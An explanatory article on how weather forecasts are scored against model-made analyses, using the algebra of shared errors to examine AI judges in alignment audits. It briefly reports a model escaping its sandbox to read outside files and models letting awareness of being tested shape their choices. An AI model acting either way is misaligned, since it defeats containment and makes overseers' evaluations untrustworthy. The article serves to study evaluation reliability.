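# What data assimilation in weather forecasting teaches about scoring models against model-made ground truth

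## How model output becomes the ground truth in weather forecasting and AI evaluation

Data assimilation is how weather centres estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A centre takes a short forecast and corrects it using the latest observations, giving more weight to whichever is likely to have the smaller error. Meteorologists call the corrected estimate the analysis. It covers the whole globe on a grid, and the next forecast starts from it. Centres also commonly score a forecast against the analysis for the date it predicted. Because a forecast model helped to produce the analysis, the two can share errors, which make the forecast look better than it is.

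People who test AI systems often have one language model grade another's answers to find out whether it is honest or follows its rules. They then treat the grader's verdict as the truth, much as forecasters treat the analysis. How similar the two practices are depends on the details of each. The weather procedure comes first because its mathematics is clearer.

### Why nobody has the true state of the atmosphere

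A weather model represents the atmosphere as a list of numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity, for every grid point at many heights. In a modern forecasting system, the list has around 10^8 values, according to *Building blocks of Data assimilation* (Fowler, 2026). Fowler gives two figures for the observations used in one update, about a million and "tens of millions", but both are smaller than the number of values to estimate.

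*From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control. The measurements are unevenly distributed, with surface stations still sparse over oceans, deserts and the poles. Satellites fill much of the gap, but they detect radiation, so temperature and humidity have to be inferred from it.

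Because there are fewer measurements than unknowns, many different atmospheric states fit the same data. Bouttier and Courtier (1999), in *Data assimilation concepts and methods*, call the problem under-determined and conclude that it needs a prior estimate. A climatological average could serve if necessary, but a short forecast from the previous analysis, called the background forecast, is much better because it carries forward information from earlier observations. It is usually good enough that assimilation adjusts it only "slightly", according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. In most places, the analysis is therefore a forecast with small corrections.

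A grid value describes a whole box of air, tens of kilometres across in some systems, while a thermometer measures only the air around it. Bouttier and Courtier point out that even a perfect measurement and a perfect analysis would therefore disagree, and they call this mismatch representativeness error. The "true state" in their equations is the best state that the model's grid can represent, so the state that an analysis is meant to estimate depends partly on the model.

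### One update, worked through

In a simple example, the background forecast for the temperature at one place is 20.0 °C, with an error variance of 1 (a typical error of 1 °C). A thermometer there reads 22.0 °C, with an error variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 °C), including the representativeness error. The problem is to find the best estimate of the temperature from these two values.

Write b for the background, o for the observation and a for the analysis, and let B and R be the error variances of background and observation. UCD's *Least Squares Method*, a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, derives the answer in a few lines. If neither source has a systematic bias, the two weights must add up to one, or the estimate would acquire a bias of its own. That leaves one number to choose, the weight W on the observation:

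a = b + W (o − b)

If the two errors are also uncorrelated, the error variance of the analysis is (1 − W)²B + W²R. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

W = B / (B + R)

Here W = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the analysis is 20.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 20.4 °C. Its error variance is (1 − W)B = 0.8, lower than that of either source. Centres combine the two sources to get this reduction in error.

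Now suppose someone wants to know how wrong the background forecast was. Against the analysis it seems wrong by 0.4 °C. Against the thermometer it seems wrong by 2.0 °C. Its actual error is unknown, though the variances suggest something near 1 °C, between the two. The thermometer makes the forecast look worse than it probably was, because the thermometer's own error goes into the difference. The analysis makes it look better, and does so by construction: whatever the temperature really was, the analysis lies only a fifth of the way from the forecast to the measurement. (How much this flatters a score on average, and at longer forecast ranges, takes a separate calculation.)

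Real systems do the same thing with matrices in place of B and R, and one observation also changes the estimate at other places. In Fowler's formula for a single observation, the correction at a second location is the covariance between the background errors at the two places, divided by B + R, times the difference o − b. If that covariance is 0.5, the estimate for a neighbouring town changes by 0.5 × 2.0 / 5 = 0.2 °C. If the covariance is zero, the estimate there doesn't change. At a place that no observation influences, the analysis is therefore identical to the background forecast, and scoring the forecast against the analysis gives an error of exactly zero. At the other extreme, the Met Office notes that a very valuable observation may sometimes outweigh the background entirely.

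The calculations so far assume that the forecast's and thermometer's errors are independent. Blayo (2025), in *An introduction to data assimilation*, shows that if the errors have a covariance c, the best weight becomes (B − c) / (B + R − 2c). With c = 0.5, the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125 and the analysis is 20.25 °C. Someone who didn't know about the covariance and kept the weight at 0.2 would calculate the analysis error variance as 0.8 when it was actually 0.96. Independence is a fair first assumption for a thermometer and a forecast model, but a much less safe one for two language models that learned from overlapping text.

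The procedure then repeats, every six hours in the Met Office's global model. The new analysis starts a forecast, which accumulates error and becomes the next background. The Dublin notes represent this growth by multiplying the error variance by a factor somewhat above 1. With a factor of 1.25, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the analysis variance of 0.8 grows back to 1.0 by the next cycle, a new observation reduces it to 0.8 again, and this can continue indefinitely. Without observations, the variance would grow from 1.0 to about 2.4 after a day and about 6 after two. Real errors don't grow without limit, but Modigliani and colleagues also say that without data assimilation, skill would quickly decline until a forecast was little better than the local climate average.

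### ERA5, and why AI weather models learn from it and face it in tests

Verification is the meteorologists' word for scoring forecasts against what happened. The "what happened" is often an analysis. When Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, track ECMWF's skill since 1981, for instance, they measure how many days ahead the forecast pressure patterns still agree well with the "verifying analysis", the one for the date in question. The other standard measure is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

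RMSE = √ (average of (forecast − reference)²)

The average runs over dates and grid points, with points near the poles counting for less because their grid boxes cover less area. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees have a mean size of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.4. The formula doesn't depend on where the reference came from, so a small RMSE means only that the forecast was close to the reference.

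Centres keep improving their assimilation systems, so a series of old analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the software. To avoid this, a centre can produce a reanalysis by running the historical observations through one fixed system. ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, goes back to 1940 and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour on a grid of about 31 km.

*Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF makes ERA5. A fixed system, the version of ECMWF's forecasting model that went into service in March 2016, works through the past in twelve-hour windows, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC. In each window, it takes a background forecast from the previous window and adjusts it to fit the observations across the whole twelve hours, as far as the model's physics allows. This technique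 is called four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), with time as the fourth dimension. The number of observations grew from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to around 24 million a day by 2019, so the share of fresh measurement in ERA5 changes over the record even though the assimilation system stays fixed.

Machine learning needs many examples in one format, but raw observations come at irregular times and places, and whole regions are missing. ERA5 provides "maps without gaps" (ECMWF, *Reanalysis*, 2026), under a licence that lets anyone train on them. Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) report in *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that developers mostly use the years from 1979, because satellite data before 1980 are so scarce. Christensen and colleagues think the availability of ERA5 arguably made the AI revolution in weather prediction possible. Hersbach,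 Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, don't expect to publish the first data from ERA5's successor until towards the end of 2027.

ERA5 is convenient for testing models for the same reasons that it is good for training them. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) use it as the ground truth in *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark for AI weather models, while noting that it is a model simulation and closer to reality for some variables than for others. Their notation makes this easy to overlook. They define the reference, *o*, as "Ground Truth", and a page later, in the formula for wind errors, they use the same letter for "observations", although the values come from the reanalysis.

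Most of the AI models in that benchmark are trained on ERA5, start their forecasts from it and are scored against it. Developers train and test them on different years. Pangu-Weather, for example, was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested on 2020. This keeps the test data out of training, but any errors the 2016 system makes every year will be in both the training and test data.

The way ERA5 is made affects AI models' scores. Rasp and colleagues found that the models' errors, relative to those of ECMWF's physical model, zigzag from one six-hour step to the next. They trace this to ERA5's twelve-hour assimilation windows. For a forecast that starts at 00 UTC, the six-hour target lies in the same window, so the AI model only has to imitate the forecasting model inside ERA5. The twelve-hour target is harder to predict because it lies in the next window, after new observations have shifted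 the estimate. If the forecasts started at 06 and 18 UTC, the zigzag would reverse. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model reproduces the effects of ERA5's assimilation schedule.

### AI judges and AI-generated labels

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers or conduct. AI-generated labels are similar, but a model writes the answers or classifications in advance, and testers treat them as correct. Suppose a laboratory has built a filter to catch deceptive answers and wants to test it on 10,000 conversations that nobody has time to read. It can have a strong model mark each conversation "deceptive" or "honest" and count how often the filter agrees. If the strong model marks a conversation with invented citations as honest, and the filter does too, the filter's score goes up.

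Laboratories now use judges for alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A prominent example is Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was handing Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, it said it had used the tool in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

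An audit of this kind involves three models. It begins with a seed, a short written instruction about what to investigate. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 seeds. An "auditor" model turns the seed into a simulated situation and talks with the target, the model under test, over many turns. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target tries to use. When the conversation ends, a "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it against a rubric for misaligned behaviour. The method is attractive because it is fast. At the launch, Anthropic said that testing a new hypothesis took minutes of human effort.

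Anthropic's own audits are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions such as safety and honesty. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, or write part of the target's reply and see how the target continues.

Anthropic cites the resulting scores as evidence of its models' alignment. In July 2026 it presented Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The alignment summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, opens with results from the same audit. It reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. An error shared by the judge and the target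 could create or hide a slight difference like this, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened here.

### How the two procedures correspond

The meteorological sources above do not compare their work with AI evaluation. The table is an inference from how the two procedures work.

| Weather forecasting | AI evaluation | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Background forecast | The judge's prior tendencies: what it is inclined to answer because of its training | A model's expectation before any new evidence |
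| Observation | Trusted label: a person's verdict, an executed check or a known outcome | Evidence from outside the model, with errors of its own |
| Analysis | Model-made label or verdict | The estimate that testers then use as the truth |

The bottom row is the weak point. An analysis takes in fresh measurements every cycle. An AI judge's verdict may contain none.

The judge receives a new transcript each time, but the transcript is the target's output, which in weather terms makes it the forecast being scored. It is good evidence of what the target wrote, but often poor evidence of whether what the target wrote was true or whether the judge has read it correctly. If a target reports that it ran the tests and they passed, a judge that sees only this sentence can assess only whether it is plausible. The log of the test run would give the judge a measurement, but in a simulated scenario the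 auditor may have invented the log too.

In the formula, a verdict without outside evidence corresponds to W = 0. The "analysis" equals the background, and a target with the same tendencies as the judge would score an error of zero however wrong both were. Meteorologists face this case in regions without observations, but neighbouring observations help there, and another cycle follows six hours later. They also estimate B and R and set W accordingly. A judge has no explicit W. Its training determines how far a log or a person's note shifts its verdict, and testers can learn this only by experiment.

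The comparison therefore holds better for some evaluations than for others, depending on what information the judge receives. In a later set of case studies, Anthropic ran Petri and then had people review the transcripts by hand, but this review came after the judge's and covered only the scenarios the auditor had staged. Some evaluations also give the judge findings about the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a procedure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examines that activity during an audit and a judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10. On 43% of the transcripts, the score was 6 or higher for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The transcript alone would not have provided this information, although the score still depends on a judge.

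In the September system card, the closest equivalent to a weather station's reading is an incident observed outside the audit. During external testing, an Anthropic partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rates the severity as low. The summary lists the incident alongside the audit result but does not use it to correct the score.

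## Calculating how much shared errors flatter a score

In own-analysis verification, a weather centre scores a forecast against analyses from the same forecasting system. Any error that the forecast and analyses share cancels out of the score. A few lines of algebra give the size of this effect, and a small change extends them to an AI judge that marks answers right or wrong.

### The error identity

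Let f be the forecast of some quantity, a the analysis for the same time, and t the true value, which nobody knows. The forecast's error is f − t and the analysis's error is a − t. A centre can observe neither, only the difference between them:

f − a = (f − t) − (a − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over many cases gives

average of (f − a)² = forecast error variance + analysis error variance − 2 × covariance of the two errors

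This form of the identity assumes that neither error has a systematic bias. If both do, mean squares replace the variances and the last term also includes the product of the two biases. A bias that the forecast and the analysis share exactly, such as both being half a degree too warm, cancels completely in f − a.

Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues, in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, a 2020 talk from the Japan Meteorological Agency, use this identity to explain why own-analysis scores can mislead. The analysis's own error makes the forecast look worse than it is, while a positive covariance makes it look better. The covariance is the correlation between the two errors multiplied by their typical sizes. Suppose the forecast's true error is 1.0 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) and the analysis's is 0.6 K. The apparent error is then √(1.00 + 0.36 − 1.2 × correlation):

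| Correlation of the two errors | Apparent forecast error | True forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 K | 1.0 K |
| 0.3 | 1.00 K | 1.0 K |
| 0.5 | 0.87 K | 1.0 K |
| 0.8 | 0.63 K | 1.0 K |

The score is right at a correlation of 0.3, where the two effects cancel. In general, this break-even correlation is half the ratio of the analysis error to the forecast error. Above it, verifying a forecast against its own model's analysis makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

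Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another forecast has a true error of 0.8 K, independent of the analysis error. Its apparent error is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0 K, so it ranks below the less accurate forecast that scores 0.63 K.

The errors of a background forecast and the analysis can be very highly correlated. In the earlier thermometer example, the background had an error variance of 1 and the thermometer had 4. The analysis moved a fifth of the way towards the thermometer, so it keeps 0.8 of the background's error, and the covariance of the two errors is 0.8. The analysis error variance is also 0.8, so the apparent error variance is 1 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. The background seems to have a typical error of 0.45 °C when the true figure is 1 °C.

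The value 0.8 appears twice because the covariance equals the analysis error variance whenever the assimilation uses the best possible weight. The apparent error variance of the background is then its true error variance minus the analysis error variance.

Giving the observations less weight makes the score more flattering. At the extreme, the whole globe is like the earlier example of a place without observations, so the correlation is 1 and the three terms cancel. Hotta and colleagues call this a "forecast-forecast cycle". Its forecasts would all get perfect scores, even as they drifted away from the real weather until they had no skill.

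### Useful observations that seem to do harm

The same algebra shows how an improvement can look like a mistake. Suppose a better thermometer reduces the observation error variance from 4 to 1. The best weight on the observation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the analysis error variance falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The background forecast for that hour is unchanged, but its apparent error rises from 0.45 to 0.71 °C because the analysis has moved further from it. Later forecasts improve because they start from the better analysis, but the same effect raises their apparent error and can hide the improvement.

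Hotta and colleagues cite *Observing‐system experiments in the ECMWF 4D‐Var data assimilation system* (Bouttier and Kelly, 2001) as an example of this apparent harm. Bouttier and Kelly left out one class of observations at a time, over six weeks in the summer and winter of 1999, to see how much each contributed. Every observing system they tested clearly improved forecasts five to seven days ahead, but not always those one to three days ahead. They also found that the choice of verification method mattered where data were scarce, as in the tropics and the southern hemisphere.

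Geer, Bauer and Lopez (2010), in *Direct 4D-Var assimilation of all-sky radiances. Part II*, ran ECMWF's system for several weeks in 2007 with and without data from microwave imagers, satellite instruments that detect water vapour, cloud and rain over the oceans. When each experiment's forecasts were scored against its own analyses, the imagers' clear-sky data seemed to make forecasts of tropical humidity near the surface worse for about two days. But with the imager data included, short forecasts agreed more closely with humidity sounders on other satellites, and their random differences from weather balloon readings shrank.

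Higher up, at about three kilometres, the imagers seemed to improve humidity forecasts during the first day. Geer and colleagues traced this apparent improvement to how ECMWF handled data from cloudy and rainy areas at the time. The system blended each observation with the background forecast, then assimilated the blend as if all of it were new data. Part of the forecast was therefore counted as evidence in the reference used to score it.

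To test the explanation, Geer and colleagues replaced each blend with the background forecast's own humidity value. These "observations" contained no new measurement of humidity, yet the scores improved even more than with the real data. They call the situation "absurd". It is the clearest experimental evidence here that reusing a forecast's own output can by itself inflate a score. An AI evaluation could inflate a score in a similar way if it gave the judge the target's summary of its own work as evidence that the work was good.

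### How long the effect lasts

The forecast and the analysis share less error at longer forecast ranges, because each new set of observations removes part of the error the analysis inherited. Peña and Toth (2014), in *Estimation of analysis and forecast error variances*, propose that if the correlation between the two errors is ρ after one assimilation cycle, it is ρ² after two and ρ³ after three. With six-hour cycles, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.36 after twelve hours and 0.13 after a day. The rule assumes that every cycle adds a similar amount of independent information.

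Peña and Toth combined this rule with the error identity and an assumption that small errors grow exponentially to estimate the correlation from apparent errors at several forecast ranges. They used autumn 2008 forecasts of the height at which pressure falls to 500 hPa, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about five and a half kilometres up. For the northern hemisphere, the estimated correlation between background and analysis errors was 0.22 at ECMWF, 0.47 at the Canadian centre, 0.56 at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and 0.60 at the US Navy's centre.

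In very short forecasts, the forecast and analysis errors are nearly the same size, so the break-even correlation is close to one half. The estimates fit this fairly well. At the shortest ranges, apparent errors were smaller than the estimated true errors for the three centres with the higher correlations, and consistent with them for ECMWF. However, these estimates depend on the assumed rule, which failed in a simulation with large analysis errors because the correlation stayed too high. The method is therefore least reliable when analysis errors are large, which is when it would be most useful.

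A simulated atmosphere avoids the need for such assumptions. Privé and Errico (2015), in *Spectral analysis of forecast error investigated with an observing system simulation experiment*, treated a 13-month run of ECMWF's model as the real weather. They generated artificial observations from it, with realistic errors and gaps, and gave them to a different forecasting system at NASA. Because they knew the "true" state everywhere, they could compare forecast scores measured against the system's own analysis with scores measured against the truth.

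For humidity about a kilometre and a half up, the measured error variance at 24 hours was only 25–50% of the true value, which made the RMSE about 30–50% too low. Temperature scores were also too good at 24 hours but close to correct by 48 hours, except at fine scales. Measured wind errors at larger scales were too small for nearly three days, and humidity errors at the largest scales were still too small after five. Shared errors in humidity evidently last much longer than the simple rule would suggest.

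Shared errors distort estimates of error growth as well as the ranking of systems. Because the score understates error more on the first day than on the second, errors seem to grow faster between the two days than they really do. Privé and Errico found that verifying forecasts against a centre's own analysis also gave the wrong spatial scales for the fastest growth. A centre that relied on this method could look for the cause of its errors in the wrong place.

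### The twin-analysis experiment

Hotta and colleagues looked for a way to measure the effect in a working system, where the truth is unknown. They ran the Japan Meteorological Agency's operational assimilation as two separate cycles, A and B, with the same model and observations. The cycles started well before the test period from different background forecasts, made by randomly varying the model's physics. The two cycles therefore gave different analyses of equal quality.

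The team then scored each forecast from cycle A against A's own analysis and against B's. The forecast error is the same in both comparisons, and the two analyses have the same error statistics, so only the covariance term in the identity can differ. Any gap between the two scores therefore measures how much more error the forecast shares with A's analysis than with B's.

At short range, forecasts looked significantly worse against the twin for every variable and region. The team says this gap usually lasted up to about two days. It lasted only about a day for the 500 hPa height and for wind at about 10 km, but three days or more for temperature at about 1.5 km and humidity at about 3 km. The gaps were largest where observations are scarce, such as in the upper stratosphere.

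They were also large enough to affect decisions. At 24 hours, the gap for the 500 hPa height was comparable to the effect of adding or removing an AMSU-A, a satellite instrument that measures temperature through the depth of the atmosphere. Centres use scores like these to decide whether a new instrument or software change is worthwhile, so the artefact can be as big as the effect they want to measure. In their 2021 abstract of the same title, Hotta and colleagues explain that the problem is worst when a centre tests new observations, because adding observations lowers the correlation.

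They advise ignoring apparent losses in own-analysis scores for forecasts up to about one day ahead, though they admit this may be controversial. That seems too lenient on its own, because Geer and colleagues' recycled forecasts produced a false gain, which a centre that discounted only losses would have accepted.

The twin cannot reveal errors that both cycles make. Hotta and colleagues used the same model in both cycles so that both analyses would have the same biases, and they describe shared bias as "very difficult to tackle". If the model makes the air over an ocean too dry and few observations correct it, both analyses will be too dry there. Both also use the same faulty measurements.

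According to the *2020 Verification workshop presentation notes* (2020), Barbara Casati asked after the talk whether the twin still had part of the original problem. Hotta replied that the method was not a complete solution and gave "a lower boundary to the scores". Going by the identity, this probably means that the gap between the scores understates the full effect of the covariance if A's forecasts still share some error with B's analyses. In the earlier 1.0 K example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 with the forecast's own analysis and 0.5 with the twin. Switching to the twin then raises the apparent error from 0.63 to 0.87 K, which is closer to the true 1.0 K but still too low.

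Forecast errors can become more alike even when the random errors in the observations are independent. Privé and Errico repeated their simulation with different random errors in the artificial observations, and the forecast errors of the two runs became more alike for up to 72 hours before they began to diverge.

### Perturbed analyses and the tuning trap

*Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo, 2015) instead suggests adding noise to the analysis before using it as the reference. The thermometer example shows why this can work. The background's true error variance is 1, but own-analysis verification gives 0.2, which is too low by exactly the analysis error variance of 0.8. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to the analysis raises the score by that amount, to 1.

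A centre can get suitable noise from an ensemble, a set of parallel assimilation runs that each receive slightly different observations. If the centre varies the observations by their expected error, the spread of the resulting analyses shows how uncertain the average analysis is. Bowler and colleagues pick one of these analyses at random and score the average background forecast against it.

Their proof uses the property of the best weights mentioned earlier. If the correction that assimilation makes, a − f, were correlated with the error left in the analysis, someone could use the correction to predict and remove part of that error, so the analysis would not be optimal. For an optimal analysis, this correlation must therefore be zero. The covariance of the forecast and analysis errors then equals the analysis error variance, which is the amount that the noise restores.

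The score equals the true one under four conditions:

- The analysis is optimal.
- The ensemble's spread equals the error of its average.
- The ensemble is large.
- The forecast being scored is the background forecast that went into that analysis.

Bowler and colleagues accept that real systems are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. Ensemble size is a fairly small problem. With N members, the error variance of the ensemble average is (N + 1)/(N − 1) times the spread, which is 1.22 times for 10 members and 1.005 times for 400. The last condition is more restrictive because it excludes the forecasts several days ahead that most people care about.

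Adding noise to an observation doesn't help, because the thermometer's error is already independent of the forecast's. Scoring against the thermometer gives an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and adding noise would raise it to 9. The remedy is useful only because the ordinary analysis shares the forecast's errors.

To test the theory, Bowler and colleagues used the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces a chaotic series of numbers:

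next x = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

The researchers used one series as the truth and added random errors with a variance of 0.001 to create observations. They then ran an assimilation system with 400 ensemble members for 200,000 cycles, and repeated this with different values for the assumed background error. The smaller this value, the more weight the system gives its forecast relative to the observations.

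When the assumed background error matched the actual one, at about 0.049, the perturbed analysis gave the same score as the truth. The unperturbed analysis gave errors that were too small at every setting. Bowler and colleagues also recorded which setting each reference would lead someone to choose:

| Reference | Assumed background error with the best forecast score |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed analysis | about 0.026 |
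| Perturbed analysis | about 0.03 |
| Truth | about 0.036 |

With an observation error variance of 0.001, a background error of 0.036 gives each observation a weight of about 0.56, while 0.026 gives it only about 0.40. Someone who tuned the system against its own analyses would therefore give the observations too little weight, which would improve the score but make the forecasts worse. Using the perturbed analysis reduces this mistake but doesn't remove it. It agrees with the truth at a setting of 0.049 but understates the error at lower settings, which makes them look better than they are.

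Bowler and colleagues also tried the method on a month of 500 hPa height forecasts from the Met Office's ensemble. Outside the tropics and up to 36 hours ahead, scores against perturbed analyses closely matched scores against observations, once the latter were corrected for observation error. At longer ranges, the errors looked larger against perturbed analyses than against observations with the same correction. The match also failed in the tropics, probably because of systematic errors that the random perturbations don't represent. Shared bias therefore limits this method as well as the twin.

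### The same calculation for right and wrong labels

An AI judge often gives one of two verdicts, such as "honest" or "deceptive". The meteorological papers deal with continuous quantities, but the same reasoning gives an exact result for these labels. Let p be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, and q the share that the labeller (an AI judge or a person) gets wrong.

With only two possible answers, the model and labeller agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in pq of the cases and both are right in (1 − p)(1 − q). If they tend to make errors on the same cases, the covariance c is positive and adds to each of these shares. Every extra case in which both are wrong also leaves one more in which both are right, since p and q are fixed. The total is

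agreement = (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq + 2c

Suppose a labeller is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. One model is 80% accurate, and its 200 errors include all of the labeller's. Another is 85% accurate, and its errors are independent of the labeller's.

| | Model that shares the labeller's errors | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 800 | 850 |
| Both right | 800 | 765 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 15 |
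| Score against the labeller | 90% | 78% |

The less accurate model scores twelve points higher. A perfect model would score 90%, because its answers would not match the 100 faulty labels. A model that copied every label would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time.

The less accurate model doesn't have to share all the labeller's errors to win. The formula can also be written as

agreement = accuracy − q + 2 × share of cases in which both are wrong

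A score is therefore too high when the model shares more than half of the labeller's errors, and too low when it shares fewer. In the example, the models tie if the less accurate one shares 40 of the 100 errors, compared with the 20 it would share by chance. Researchers have to measure whether real language models' errors overlap this much.

When there are more than two possible answers, the model and labeller can both be wrong and still disagree. The score therefore depends on how often they give the same wrong answer, not just on how often both are wrong.

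The second formula also shows that a labeller with a 10% error rate can shift a score by at most ten points either way. That limit is less reassuring for rare behaviour, which alignment evaluations often look for. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, and a judge finds 250 of them with no false alarms, for an error rate of only 2.5%. A filter that flags the same 250 agrees with the judge every time, so it appears to catch all the deception even though it misses half.

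Now suppose the laboratory improves the filter so that it catches another 150 deceptive conversations. Agreement falls from 100% to 98.5%, and the extra catches look like false alarms. Similarly, the better evidence in Geer and colleagues' humidity data made the forecasts look worse.

### What a second run of an AI judge would reveal

The closest equivalent to a twin analysis would be a second run of the same judge on the same transcripts with the same rubric. The verdicts may differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. But a second run reveals less than a twin does in weather forecasting. A forecast from cycle A is built from A's earlier analyses, and scoring it against the twin removes that link. The model being evaluated usually writes its answers before the judge gives any verdict, so there is often no such link to remove.

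A second run of the judge is useful if developers have already used the first to choose between models. Suppose a laboratory scores 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Part of that version's lead is probably luck in the verdicts. The luck would be different in a second run, so the drop in the version's score would show roughly how much the selection had raised the first score.

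A second run would not reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, a judge always gets 80 wrong and guesses at random on another 40. Each run contains about 100 errors, which makes the judge 90% accurate, but two runs disagree on only about 20 cases, which makes it 98% consistent. If the target shares the 80 fixed errors, they raise its score in both runs.

This also rules out a simple version of Bowler and colleagues' remedy. Their perturbed analysis needs an ensemble whose spread matches its actual error, and repeated runs of this judge vary far too little. Rewording the rubric or reordering the answers could expose some of the 80 errors, if they depend on wording or order. It would not expose errors the judge makes consistently, for example if it always labels an invented citation as real. Finding those takes evidence from outside the judge, such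 as a search for the cited paper.

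## Choosing the analysis or the AI judge to score against

Testers rarely have enough outside evidence to check every case, so most scores still depend on an analysis or an AI judge. Which one they choose can change which system comes out ahead. A weather centre can score each system against that system's own analysis, score all systems against one common analysis, use another centre's analysis, or report results against several references. People who test AI systems have much the same options with judges.

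### The case for each kind of analysis

At hour zero, a forecast is identical to the analysis it starts from, so it has no error against that analysis but already has one against any other. If ECMWF's operational analysis puts a town at 20.4 °C and ERA5 puts it at 19.9 °C, a forecast that starts from the operational analysis begins with a 0.5 °C error against ERA5, even though ERA5 may be the one that is wrong.

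Rasp and colleagues wrote the rules of WeatherBench 2 to avoid this penalty. They score AI models against ERA5, but they score HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, against ECMWF's operational analysis. Scoring HRES against ERA5 instead raises its errors, mostly at short range. For temperature two metres above the ground, part of the increase persists in longer forecasts, probably because of a systematic difference between the two analyses. (In WeatherBench 2 and the studies below that use its data, the "operational analysis" is the HRES forecast at hour zero, which differs slightly from ECMWF's official analysis near the surface.)

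Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, followed the same rule when they studied the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. They contrast this with Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, who started AI models from the operational analysis and also scored them against it, because ERA5 isn't available when a forecaster needs it. Pasche and colleagues object that this puts the AI models at a disadvantage, because the models were trained on ERA5. Both approaches are reasonable. Using the operational analysis suits a forecasting office, which needs to know which system works best with the data it has that morning, while a researcher may care more about how well a model has learned to predict the atmosphere as ERA5 represents it.

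A serious drawback of scoring each system against its own analysis is that the systems are no longer measured against the same reference, and each starts with a perfect score however poor its analysis is. Hotta and colleagues describe a "forecast-forecast cycle" that ignores observations altogether, and it would win under this rule. The analyses may also contain different amounts of information. For a forecast starting at 00 UTC, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis has a look-ahead of only three hours. Rasp and colleagues cite a test of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, in which RMSE differed by up to 5% between start times with the longer and shorter look-ahead.

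A centre can change where the forecast starts instead of changing the reference. ECMWF ran a set of ten-day forecasts from ERA5, using the same version of its physical model that produced ERA5. WeatherBench 2 includes them as a baseline, so a physical model and an AI model can both start from ERA5 and be scored against it. This removes the hour-zero penalty. But the baseline uses an older model on a coarser grid, so it probably understates the accuracy of ECMWF's current forecasts.

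Scoring every system against one common analysis is simpler, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. But a common analysis still favours some systems over others unless it shares the same amount of error with each of them.

Another centre's analysis might come closer to this. Suppose two forecasts have true error variances of 1.00 and 0.81, and a third centre's analysis has an error variance of 0.50, with errors independent of both forecasts' errors. Against that analysis, the forecasts score 1.50 and 1.31. The ranking and the gap of 0.19 are both right, but the better forecast's advantage looks like 13% instead of 19%. Independence is difficult to achieve because centres use many of the same satellites and weather stations, and a third centre's model may resemble one competitor's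 more than the other's.

Since no analysis is certain to be neutral, it helps to report scores against more than one kind of reference. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the second version of its AI forecasting model, AIFS Single, does this. It compares the new version with its predecessor, twice a day from January to March 2026, for forecasts one to ten days ahead in eleven regions. One block of results scores both versions against a common ECMWF analysis, and another scores them against observations. For each variable and region, the scorecard shows whether the new version did better or worse and marks the differences that are statistically significant. If a gain appears against the analysis but not against observations, readers have reason to be suspicious of it.

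### How the 2026 results changed with the reference

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give a clear example of how much can depend on the reference. They took 48-hour forecasts of temperature over land in 2020 from HRES and three AI models, and calculated each one's RMSE twice:

| Forecast | RMSE against ERA5 | RMSE against ECMWF's operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
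| HRES | 1.602 K | 0.956 K |
| GraphCast | 0.975 K | 1.355 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.083 K | 1.333 K |
| FuXi | 1.016 K | 1.407 K |

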